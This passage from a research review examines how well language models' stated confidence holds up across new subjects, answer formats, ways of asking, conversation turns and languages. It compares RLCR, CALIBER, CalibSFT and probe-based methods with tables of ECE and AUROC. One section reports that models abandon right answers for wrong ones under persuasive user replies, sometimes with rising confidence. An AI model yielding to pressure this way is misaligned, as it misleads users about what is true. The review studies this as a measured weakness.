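| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR made calibration on the new sets worse than it was before training, which is a concern for developers who run RLVR after confidence training. RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's ECE on those sets, to 0.21, but that is still seven times the RLCR model's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure is for questions with both supporting paragraphs in place. On held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training, the ECE was 0.08.

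On the new sets, RLCR beats the classifier slightly in ECE (0.21 against 0.24) and by much more in AUROC (0.68 against 0.58). The ECE advantage looks even weaker when the results are split by set and ordered by difficulty. GPQA has multiple-choice science questions written by experts.

| Question set | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, untrained | ECE, classifier | ECE, RLCR |
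|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.5% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8% | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

RLCR's advantage over the classifier in average ECE comes entirely from SimpleQA, a very hard dataset. Without it, the average would be 0.18 for RLCR and 0.16 for the classifier. But RLCR had a better AUROC than the classifier on all six datasets.

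RLCR's ECE is lowest on TriviaQA and rises towards both ends of the table, as expected when accuracy moves away from its level in training. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its mean confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, a difference of 15 points where accuracy differs by 79. The untrained model's perfect ECE on CommonsenseQA is mostly luck, since it was highly confident on every set and its accuracy happened to match that confidence on this one. Still, the untrained model's confidence scores would have served a user better if they asked only such easy questions.

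RLVR lowered accuracy by 8 points on MATH-500 and raised it by almost 7 on GSM8K, though its average accuracy on new questions appears unchanged. RLCR's 2.3-point lead over RLVR in average accuracy comes almost entirely from these two mathematics sets.

The transfer is modest by Brier score. A constant confidence equal to the model's true accuracy on each set, the stricter baseline used earlier, would match or beat RLCR on five of the six new sets. The exception is TriviaQA, where RLCR scored 0.20 and the constant would score 0.24. On SimpleQA, RLCR scored 0.24 and the constant would score 0.11. However, setting the constant requires graded answers from each new set, which RLCR did not have.

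Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. With OLMo 2 7B, RLCR's ECE on the new sets was 0.20, compared with 0.48 for both the untrained model and RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the untrained model and 0.29 for RLVR. But on HotpotQA itself, Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23 after training and an AUROC of only 0.58. The proof does cover those questions, so training evidently did not reach the optimum in this case.

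### What the written analysis adds

RLCR changes the reward and also asks the model to analyse its own uncertainty in writing. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis and asked the RLVR model to write one.

| Model | Analysis | HotpotQA, ECE | New sets, ECE | New sets, average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 142 |
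| RLVR | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 221 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 179 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 300 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Accuracy hardly changed when the RLCR model skipped the analysis, so leaving it out is a reasonable way to save tokens. But that model had written the analysis throughout its training, and the experiment doesn't show how well a model that had never written one would do.

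Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated confidences contradict each other, which can be done without graded answers. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and summed the averages. If only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. A model that gives "French" 70% in some responses and "Italian" 60% in others is overconfident in at least one of them, whatever the right answer is. On HotpotQA, RLCR's sums were close to 1. On new datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than RLVR's. A sum below 1 would not prove good calibration, since a model can give low confidence to every answer, including the right one.

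### Training on mathematics

For a second run, Damani and colleagues used 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics questions. RLCR produced generic analyses on these problems, so the team also tried a variant that began with supervised training on 500 solutions. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had added specific analyses to these solutions but no confidence numbers.

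The mathematics figures below average three sets, and the new sets are the non-mathematical ones from before plus HotpotQA.

| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | New sets, accuracy | New sets, ECE | New sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
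| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Supervised start, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| The same, with a clearer prompt | 72.5% | 0.09 | 0.75 | 49.8% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The variant with the supervised start had the best calibration on new subjects but by far the worst accuracy. It scored 12 points lower than plain RLCR on CommonsenseQA and 11 points lower on GPQA. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that the model often identified the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there restored most of the accuracy. It also removed part of the calibration gain and most of the AUROC gain, probably because the model had ranked its answers partly by recognizing these arbitrary ones, which are easy to tell from good ones.

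Both runs used the same model and method, so they can also be compared by training subject. On SimpleQA, RLCR's ECE was 0.34 after training on HotpotQA and 0.54 after mathematics. Practice with missing evidence may have helped, but the model was also less accurate on the HotpotQA questions during training, which alone would make it state lower confidence. On GPQA, ECE was lower after mathematics (0.10) than after HotpotQA (0.16). Training on HotpotQA also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.72 on MATH-500 and from 0.52 to 0.74 on GSM8K. This seems to conflict with the claim in *Confidence is Not Universal* that training on retrieval doesn't help with reasoning, although HotpotQA requires some retrieval and some reasoning.

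### One confidence before reasoning and one after

RLCR compares the model's stated confidence with a single right-or-wrong outcome, which is a noisy signal of how hard a question is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model states its chance of solving the question, and the reward compares this with the share of its sampled answers to that question that are right. After answering, it states its confidence in that answer, and the reward compares this with the outcome, as in RLCR. If six of eight sampled answers are right, the first confidence should be 75% in every response, while the second should be high in the six right responses and low in the other two.

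Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on the same type of Big-Math problems and tested the second confidence. They also reran RLVR and RLCR from the same starting models with the same training algorithm, so the methods in each row below are comparable.

| Model | Question set | ECE, start | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
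| 7B | Big-Math (in training) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| | GPQA | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 30B | Big-Math (in training) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | GPQA | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
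| | SimpleQA | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Other researchers have reproduced the main result of Damani and colleagues with different models. On every new dataset, RLVR worsened calibration and RLCR improved it. CALIBER improved it further, mostly by correcting the overall level of confidence, since its AUROC was clearly higher than RLCR's only for the larger model on GPQA and TriviaQA.

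In the extreme case, SimpleQA, both models answered about 5% of questions correctly, after training on problems of which they solved around 80%. The smaller CALIBER model's mean confidence on SimpleQA was probably about 35%, far below its confidence on mathematics but still about seven times its accuracy. Always stating 5% would give a Brier score of about 0.05, while CALIBER scored 0.16 with the smaller model and 0.21 with the larger. The stated confidences were still of some use for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.67.

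The GPQA comparison for the larger model needs some care because RLCR's accuracy fell from a starting 54% to 43%, while CALIBER's was 58%, so the two ECEs describe rather different sets of answers. CALIBER's lead also shrinks against stronger alternatives. In one of these, the model states a single confidence after its answer, and the reward compares that confidence with the average of the answer's outcome and the share of sampled answers that are right. On SimpleQA with the larger model, this version had an ECE of 0.37, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.40, but its AUROC was lower.

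Finlay and colleagues tested whether it matters which confidence is paired with which target. They swapped the targets, so that the first confidence had to predict the individual outcome and the second the share of right answers. On Big-Math, the smaller model's ECE was 0.02 with the swap, no worse than without it. On all three new datasets, the swap raised ECE for both models. For example, the smaller model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.08 to 0.13. The researchers suggest that estimating the chance of success from the question alone trains the model to recognize the question's subject and difficulty, which would help on unfamiliar questions, but they have not tested this directly.

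### A narrow starting range

When Finlay and colleagues trained both of CALIBER's confidences together from the start, the first confidence soon collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore trained it alone for the first 400 steps with the smaller model and the first 100 with the larger. Wang and colleagues argue that a related problem limits this whole family of methods. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that nearly always writes 90% or 95% rarely gets rewarded for writing 40%, even when 40% would score higher. They call the range of values a model writes before reinforcement learning its confidence prior.

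Their argument rests on how such training adjusts probabilities. The push towards each number is

(probability of writing the number) × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.98 and "40%" with probability 0.02. Writing "40%" gets 0.30 more reward on average, but the push towards it is only 0.02 × 0.296, or about 0.006. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.076, nearly 13 times as strong. In practice the model learns from a few sampled responses, and the chance that at least one of eight contains "40%" is about 15%.

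Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three reward methods, including RLCR, and found that eight responses to a question contained on average fewer than 5.3 different confidence values. ECE fell during training, but so did AUROC, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. They conclude that the model only switches between a few frequently used values to get the average right. Their test results don't support the strongest form of this conclusion, because RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on eight mathematics sets, which shows that the model did learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC may look worse during training because the training keeps only questions that the model sometimes but not always answers correctly, which makes a question's difficulty a less useful clue to whether the answer is right.

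Their remedy is CalibSFT, the supervised stage described earlier. It trains on equal numbers of examples for each confidence target, so the model is already using the whole confidence scale when reinforcement learning starts. Starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 combinations of reward method and question set, and the gains for RLCR and one other method held up over three repeated runs.

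### Rewards or supervised targets

Comparing published figures across methods is mostly misleading. Li and colleagues' ConfTuner and RLCR both trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, and the model's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.35 after ConfTuner and 0.06 after RLCR. But ConfTuner trained on 2,000 answers, whereas RLCR sampled 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions and also taught its model to reason at length and comment on its own uncertainty.

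Wang and colleagues made a much more closely matched comparison. They gave the same base model, Qwen3-8B, supervised training alone, RLCR alone, or both, using questions from one pool of mathematics problems. The new question sets cover trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | New sets, accuracy | New sets, ECE | New sets, AUROC |
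|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Supervised training (CalibSFT) and RLCR calibrated the model equally well on mathematics. On the new datasets, supervised training gave the lower ECE and RLCR the higher AUROC. AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61 after supervised training, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that such training generalizes poorly. The lower ECE is also less impressive than it looks, because training targets spread evenly over the scale pull the model towards mid-range confidence. That suits very hard datasets, but on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time, the ECE was 0.31 after CalibSFT and 0.06 after RLCR.

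But another of their experiments weakens the case for rewards. To compare different targets, they ran the supervised stage on a smaller selection of 2,700 questions, with one right and one wrong answer to each. This gave an AUROC of 0.68 on the same eight new sets, almost as high as RLCR's 0.69, and the same Brier score of 0.31. The choice of examples therefore mattered about as much for ranking as the choice between supervised and reward training. The results of ADVICE, which also trains on a right and a wrong answer to each question, are consistent with this.

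Damani and colleagues also used supervised training to build a classifier, and the reward's clear advantage over it was again in AUROC. But the classifier was a separate model that judged another model's answers and never wrote a confidence, so either the training method or the use of a separate model could explain the difference. They also applied the squared-error reward to a finished RLVR model, changing only how it wrote the analysis and the confidence. On the new sets, its ECE was 0.25, close to RLCR's 0.21, but its AUROC was only 0.57, compared with RLCR's 0.68, so training with a reward doesn't guarantee good ranking either. They suspect that RLVR had left the model with too little variety in its output, which would fit the argument about narrow priors. Wang and colleagues, however, found that a method that trains confidence after RLVR did at least as well as RLCR on new sets, with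 an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.70.

On this evidence, reward training has not been shown to carry calibration over to new subjects any better, and its advantage in ranking is small at most. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, but it also involved more training. The combination's average Brier score on the eight new sets was 0.23, compared with 0.31 for RLCR alone. Giving every answer in a set the same confidence, equal to the model's true accuracy on that set, would have scored about 0.21.

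## New answer formats and new ways of asking for confidence

Confidence fine-tuning usually teaches a model to answer in one format, by picking a letter or writing a short answer, and then give its confidence on a particular scale. In use, questions may come with or without answer options, and a user may want a percentage, a phrase, or advice on which of two answers to check first. A new answer format changes what the model has to judge. But a model with a single internal estimate of its chance of being right should adapt easily to a new way of asking for confidence, which changes only how it reports that estimate.

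### Multiple choice and free answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained confidence on MMLU questions either with or without the answer options, then tested it on the other format. Their confidence was the output of a probe or a token probability, not a written number. With LoRA and a prompt, it worked almost as well on the new format as on the one used in training. Moving from free answers to multiple choice was easier than the reverse. The probe, which uses the activations of an unchanged model, failed to carry over from multiple choice to free answers, while LoRA with a prompt, trained only on multiple choice, beat even a probe trained on free answers.

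The paper doesn't explain why one direction is harder. Lucky guesses probably aren't the reason, because they should hurt both directions equally. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options, a quarter of its guesses are right, so ideal training teaches it to give 100% confidence when it knows the answer and 25% when it guesses. Without options, nearly all its guesses are wrong, so it is 25 points too confident on 60% of the questions, which gives an ECE of 0.15. A model trained without options learns to give its guesses 0% confidence, which is 25 points too low when options are listed, so its ECE is also 0.15.

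A more likely reason is that listed options make correctness easier to estimate, because the model only has to compare a few given answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen letter predicted correctness well, and did so better in more capable models. For free answers, the length-adjusted probability of the text was generally a poor predictor and didn't improve in the same way with capability. A model trained to state its confidence on multiple choice may therefore come to rely on a comparison it can't make without options.

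Free answers can also be wrong in more ways than single-letter answers. The grader had instructions to reject an answer that wasn't specific enough or that offered two different solutions, and a single letter can have neither fault. Training on free answers therefore exposes a model to these faults as well as to factual mistakes, while the only errors in training on letters are wrong choices.

The probe's failure fits this account, because a probe can use only what is easy to read from the frozen activations. On free answers, the probe did about as well as classifiers built on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning without using the model that answered. So the probe may have learned little more than which questions tend to be hard. LoRA can change the activations, so training could make it easier to read from them whether an answer fits its question. Kapoor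 and colleagues didn't test this explanation of the asymmetry directly.

The closest evidence on stated confidence comes from the single-dataset experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, described earlier. MMLU-Pro questions are answered with a letter, usually one of ten, and TriviaQA questions with a few words. Calibration carried over better from letters to words than from words to letters, the opposite of what Kapoor and colleagues found. For both models, AUROC rose by no more than 0.05 in either direction. But the two datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format.

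### Short answers and long ones

An answer's probability falls as tokens are added, even if the answer is entirely true. Ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, have an overall probability of only 0.35. Kapoor and colleagues checked whether their trained confidence had the same flaw and found no consistent relationship with answer length on MMLU. This rules out a crude penalty for long answers, but MMLU answers are short, and the result doesn't establish that confidence is equally accurate at every length.

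Their programming test, described earlier, is a bigger change in format, since a program is much longer than a phrase and one mistake can make it fail. The ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved for only one. The subject changed along with the length, so either could be responsible for these mixed results.

Confidence is also harder to state for a text with many claims. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. A model that has practised only on single facts hasn't learned to combine probabilities in this way, or to decide which claim its number refers to. Band and colleagues' model wrote confidence into whole paragraphs, but they trained it on paragraphs from the start, so neither their results nor the other experiments described here show whether confidence learned on short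 answers carries over to long texts.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues directly tested a new way of asking for confidence, using models trained for the purpose. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, it sees two questions, says which one it is more confident of answering correctly, and then answers both. They trained the comparison task on 2,000 question pairs from each of the three training sets. For each pair, the target was the question on which the model's ten sampled answers agreed more.

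Scores on the rating and comparison tasks are nearly on the same scale. The rating score is AUROC, and the comparison score is how often the model picks the question it gets right, among pairs in which it gets exactly one right. A model that chose by comparing the confidence numbers it would have given each question separately should score about the same on both tasks. Choosing should be a little easier, though, because the two questions in each pair always had different levels of agreement.

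The table gives these scores on the three question sets that were not used in training. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | Task | Question set | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rating | TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| | | MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| | | LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | Comparing | TruthfulQA | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
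| | | MetaMedQA | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| | | LegalBench | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Rating | TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| | | MetaMedQA | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| | | LegalBench | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| | Comparing | TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| | | MetaMedQA | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | | LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

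Training a model to rate its confidence or to compare two questions mostly helped with the task it was trained on, even on unfamiliar subjects, but didn't reliably help with the other. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini trained to rate its confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for its stated confidence, but it picked the right question from a pair only 44% of the time. Training to compare also did little for calibration, probably because that training never shows the model a number.

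Transfer between rating and comparing is weak and unpredictable but not completely absent, although Steyvers and colleagues describe it as a failure in both directions. On MetaMedQA, training to rate raised GPT-4.1-mini's comparison score from 0.66 to 0.74, and training to compare raised Llama's AUROC for rating from 0.54 to 0.58. Both gains were statistically significant. On MMLU-Pro, one of the sets used in training, training to compare raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for rating from 0.52 to 0.60.

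Training on both tasks together improved rating further. Across the three new sets combined, AUROC rose from 0.73 after training on rating alone to 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama. Llama's calibration error (ECE) also fell to 0.05 on MetaMedQA and 0.03 on LegalBench, but stayed at 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

On the comparison task, the benefit of combined training depended on the model. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often the model picked the question on which its sampled answers agreed more. Adding rating practice to comparison practice raised this share from 0.67 to 0.73 for GPT-4.1-mini but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.66 for Llama. Combined training may also have helped simply because it used more examples. If it pooled the two training sets, GPT-4.1-mini was trained on about 10,800 examples, compared with 4,800 for rating alone.

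The tasks differ in timing as well as in form. The model rates its confidence after writing an answer, which it can take into account, but it compares two questions before answering either. Finlay and colleagues treat confidence before and after answering as two different quantities with different training targets, so the difference in timing may explain some of the missing transfer. Having the model answer both questions before comparing them would separate the effect of timing from that of form.

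### One internal signal or several

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines, not as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. Their results also fit another explanation, that the model has a single estimate of its chance of being right but must learn to use it separately in each kind of response. Before confidence training, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on GSM8K barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53), yet the model picked the question it would get right in 75% of the pairs. This suggests that it had some information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect. The extra gain from joint training also suggests that the two tasks share something.

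Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without confidence fine-tuning. They trained one linear probe on the models' activations to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 samples, and another to predict the confidence it states. A linear probe is a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

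In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy and stated confidence could both be read from the activations, but the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar report the same separation in all three models. They conclude that the models' activations contain good information about accuracy, but that the models don't use it when they state their confidence.

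Near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a value near zero is the default. Perpendicular probes can even make identical predictions. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, but their outputs always agree. The two probes also used different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence. Stronger evidence of a disconnect is that models' stated confidence is often poor, while a probe can predict their accuracy quite well.

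Miao and Ungar also changed the models' activations directly. They took the average difference between a model's activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence on the same question, then added multiples of that difference to the activations while the model was responding. On competition mathematics, this moved Mistral 7B's mean stated confidence between 23% and 99%. A difference computed from mathematics questions alone moved Llama 3.1 8B's confidence on trivia between 6% and 77%, but moved Qwen2.5-7B's only between 53% and 64%.

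In at least two of the models, something like a general dial for stated confidence works across subjects. Turning it changes the level of confidence without making the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence fine-tuning might work partly by turning such a dial down, which would explain why ECE often falls on new subjects when AUROC barely changes. Miao and Ungar combine the two findings to correct confidence question by question. Their method estimates the model's accuracy from its activations and adjusts the dial to match, which they report reduces calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7.

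The way of asking also mattered. When Qwen2.5-7B rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. The directions opposed each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63, when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and recommend asking for confidence in a separate run. Training can evidently overcome it, since the models that Damani and colleagues trained solve the problem and rate their confidence in one response and still rank their answers fairly well. Miao and Ungar examined no model with confidence fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether training does this by connecting the two directions.

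### Other scales and other wordings

A smaller change is to keep asking for a rating but alter the scale or the wording. Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 seemed to write only percentages it had seen in training, which suggests that it had learned a fixed set of responses more than a scale. Steyvers and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem. They based their confidence targets on agreement among ten samples, which allows only a few possible values, so they shifted each target by a random amount of up to 5 points to stop the model from memorizing them.

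Neither precaution nor theory covers a request for confidence in a form the model hasn't practised. For example, ConfTuner's loss acts on the probabilities the model assigns to the numbers 0 to 100, and its proof does not extend to a model that has to choose between "likely" and "almost certain". Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to use words as well as numbers, but they tested each version only on the form it had practised. Hayes and colleagues changed the form after training. Their model ranked answers less well when it wrote a probability than when it gave the yes-or-no judgement it had practised.

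In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a request changes the confidence stated by models without confidence training. They asked nine models for their confidence in the same answers in seven ways. Some requests varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10) and the key word ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"), while others asked the model to choose from 13 phrases, with or without letters in front of them. The researchers converted all responses to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation across the seven requests for each answer.

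Across different ways of asking, the standard deviation of confidence averaged about 10 percentage points. It was 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 25 for the smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, where picking confidence at random would have given 27. In one extreme case, GPT-4o's confidence in an answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the request. Changing the scale or key word did less harm than asking for phrases, especially in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

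We can use the expected Brier score given earlier to estimate the effect of this variation. If the average confidence over all wordings were right, using one wording at random would add the variance across wordings to the Brier score. A standard deviation of 10 points would add about 0.01, which is small next to typical scores of around 0.2. A standard deviation of 25 points would add about 0.06, which is more than the improvement from many training methods. A wording can also shift every number in the same direction, which is worse because the errors would not cancel out over many answers.

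Xia and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is the most sensitive to rewording of the five methods they tested. The comparison is uneven, because they reworded the request for confidence when testing stated confidence but the request for an answer when testing the other methods. When they also tested stated confidence by rewording the request for an answer, its standard deviation was about 3 points, compared with 8 for answer probability and 6 for the probability of "True".

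A model that always states 90% would get a perfect score for steadiness, so steadiness isn't enough by itself. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured how much more confidence varies between answers with different meanings to the same question than between equivalent answers. Stated confidence scored 0.065, lower than the 0.091 for random numbers. Seo and colleagues similarly found that the confidence untrained models state barely depends on their answers. The only trained model in Xia and colleagues' study was a small separate classifier that judged the answers. Its confidence was very steady, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, but it scored only 0.072, so it hardly responded to changes in meaning either.

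### When the user objects

In conversation, a model may be asked for its confidence after someone has disputed its answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions, replied with messages meant to persuade them to change their answers, and measured calibration at each turn. They obtained stated confidence by prompting alone. The trained alternative, MTCal, was a probe on the models' activations. The table gives the ECE for the first answer and for the answer after one persuasive reply. SciQ contains science questions, and Natural Questions contains questions people typed into a search engine.

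| Model | Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Stated, untrained | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| | Trained probe | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Stated, untrained | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| | Trained probe | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Stated, untrained | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
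| | Trained probe | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.02 |

The ECE of stated confidence rose in eight of the nine cases. Part of the rise is probably a base-rate shift, since Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy fell because it switched from a right answer to a wrong one far more often than the reverse. But confidence can also rise when it should fall. In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence, measured by its answer probability, rose, the model had just abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. The replies were designed to persuade, so ordinary conversations may do less harm.

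The probe stayed calibrated because its training included later turns and matched confidence to accuracy at each turn separately. A version trained to be calibrated over all turns together did much worse, with an ECE for Llama on TriviaQA of 0.07 on the first answer and 0.21 on the second. Averaging over turns lets overconfidence on some turns cancel underconfidence on others, as happens when easy and hard question sets are pooled. Changing the question set mattered much less. A probe trained on TriviaQA conversations was almost as well calibrated on the other two sets as probes trained on those sets. The test did not include models trained to state their confidence, but the result suggests that their graded examples should include answers given after a challenge, with accuracy checked separately for each turn.

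## New languages

No published study appears to have trained a model in English to state its confidence and then measured its stated confidence in other languages, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from models without confidence training, from probes trained in one language and applied to others, and from models fine-tuned to give a probability for each answer option.

A model's stated confidence could become less reliable in a new language for several reasons. The model may get fewer questions right, which is a base-rate shift that can be corrected with about a hundred graded answers. Its internal signal of which answers are right may also be weaker, and adjusting the confidence numbers can't fix that. The words for confidence may also mean something different in the new language, so the model would need a new mapping from its internal signal to those words.

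### The gap before confidence training

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families in over 100 languages, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. On MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU in 15 languages, Llama 3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other 14, while its accuracy was 61% in English and averaged 41% elsewhere. AUROC was higher in English for all eight models, by 0.06 to 0.16, and ECE was lower in English for seven. The gap was smallest for Qwen3, whose training data cover 119 languages. Its ECE was 12% in English and 14% elsewhere.

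Zhou and colleagues found Llama 3 underconfident outside English. Its mean confidence over all 15 languages was 36%, compared with an accuracy of 43%. A fall in accuracy alone would have made it overconfident, so something else must have lowered its option probabilities. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, though, because the results for Chinese seem inconsistent. The reported accuracy of 23%, ECE of 0.42 and AUROC of 0.51 together imply a Brier score of about 0.35 or more, but the reported score is 0.20. Either ECE and the Brier score treat confidence differently here or one of the two values is wrong.

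Zhou and colleagues also measured confidence inside the models by applying the output layer to each earlier layer's activations and reading off the probability of the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best in the late-middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. For each language, they averaged the probabilities from the layers that had outperformed the last one on graded questions. This lowered Llama 3's average ECE from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, so the middle layers contained information about correctness that the final probabilities had lost. For Aya, a model built for many languages, ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.11 but AUROC stayed at 0.68.

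Models that haven't been trained to state their confidence show a similar gap between English and other languages. Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3 rate its own answers from 1 to 9 and took the expected rating as its confidence. On MKQA, a set of translated search questions, ECE was 0.27 in English and averaged 0.41 in other languages. On translated school mathematics, it was 0.13 in English and averaged 0.24 in other languages. Accuracy on the mathematics fell from 64% in English to an average of 44% in seven other languages, enough to explain the whole increase in ECE. *MlingConf* (2024), which tested three methods including stated confidence, also found calibration clearly best in English.

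The gap may be smaller in newer models. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), translating questions into Marathi changed the calibration and discrimination of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only modestly, with the larger losses in Claude's factual recall. The paper probably measured stated confidence, since users cannot see Claude's token probabilities. Results from one language are only weak evidence of a smaller gap.

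### A probe trained in French

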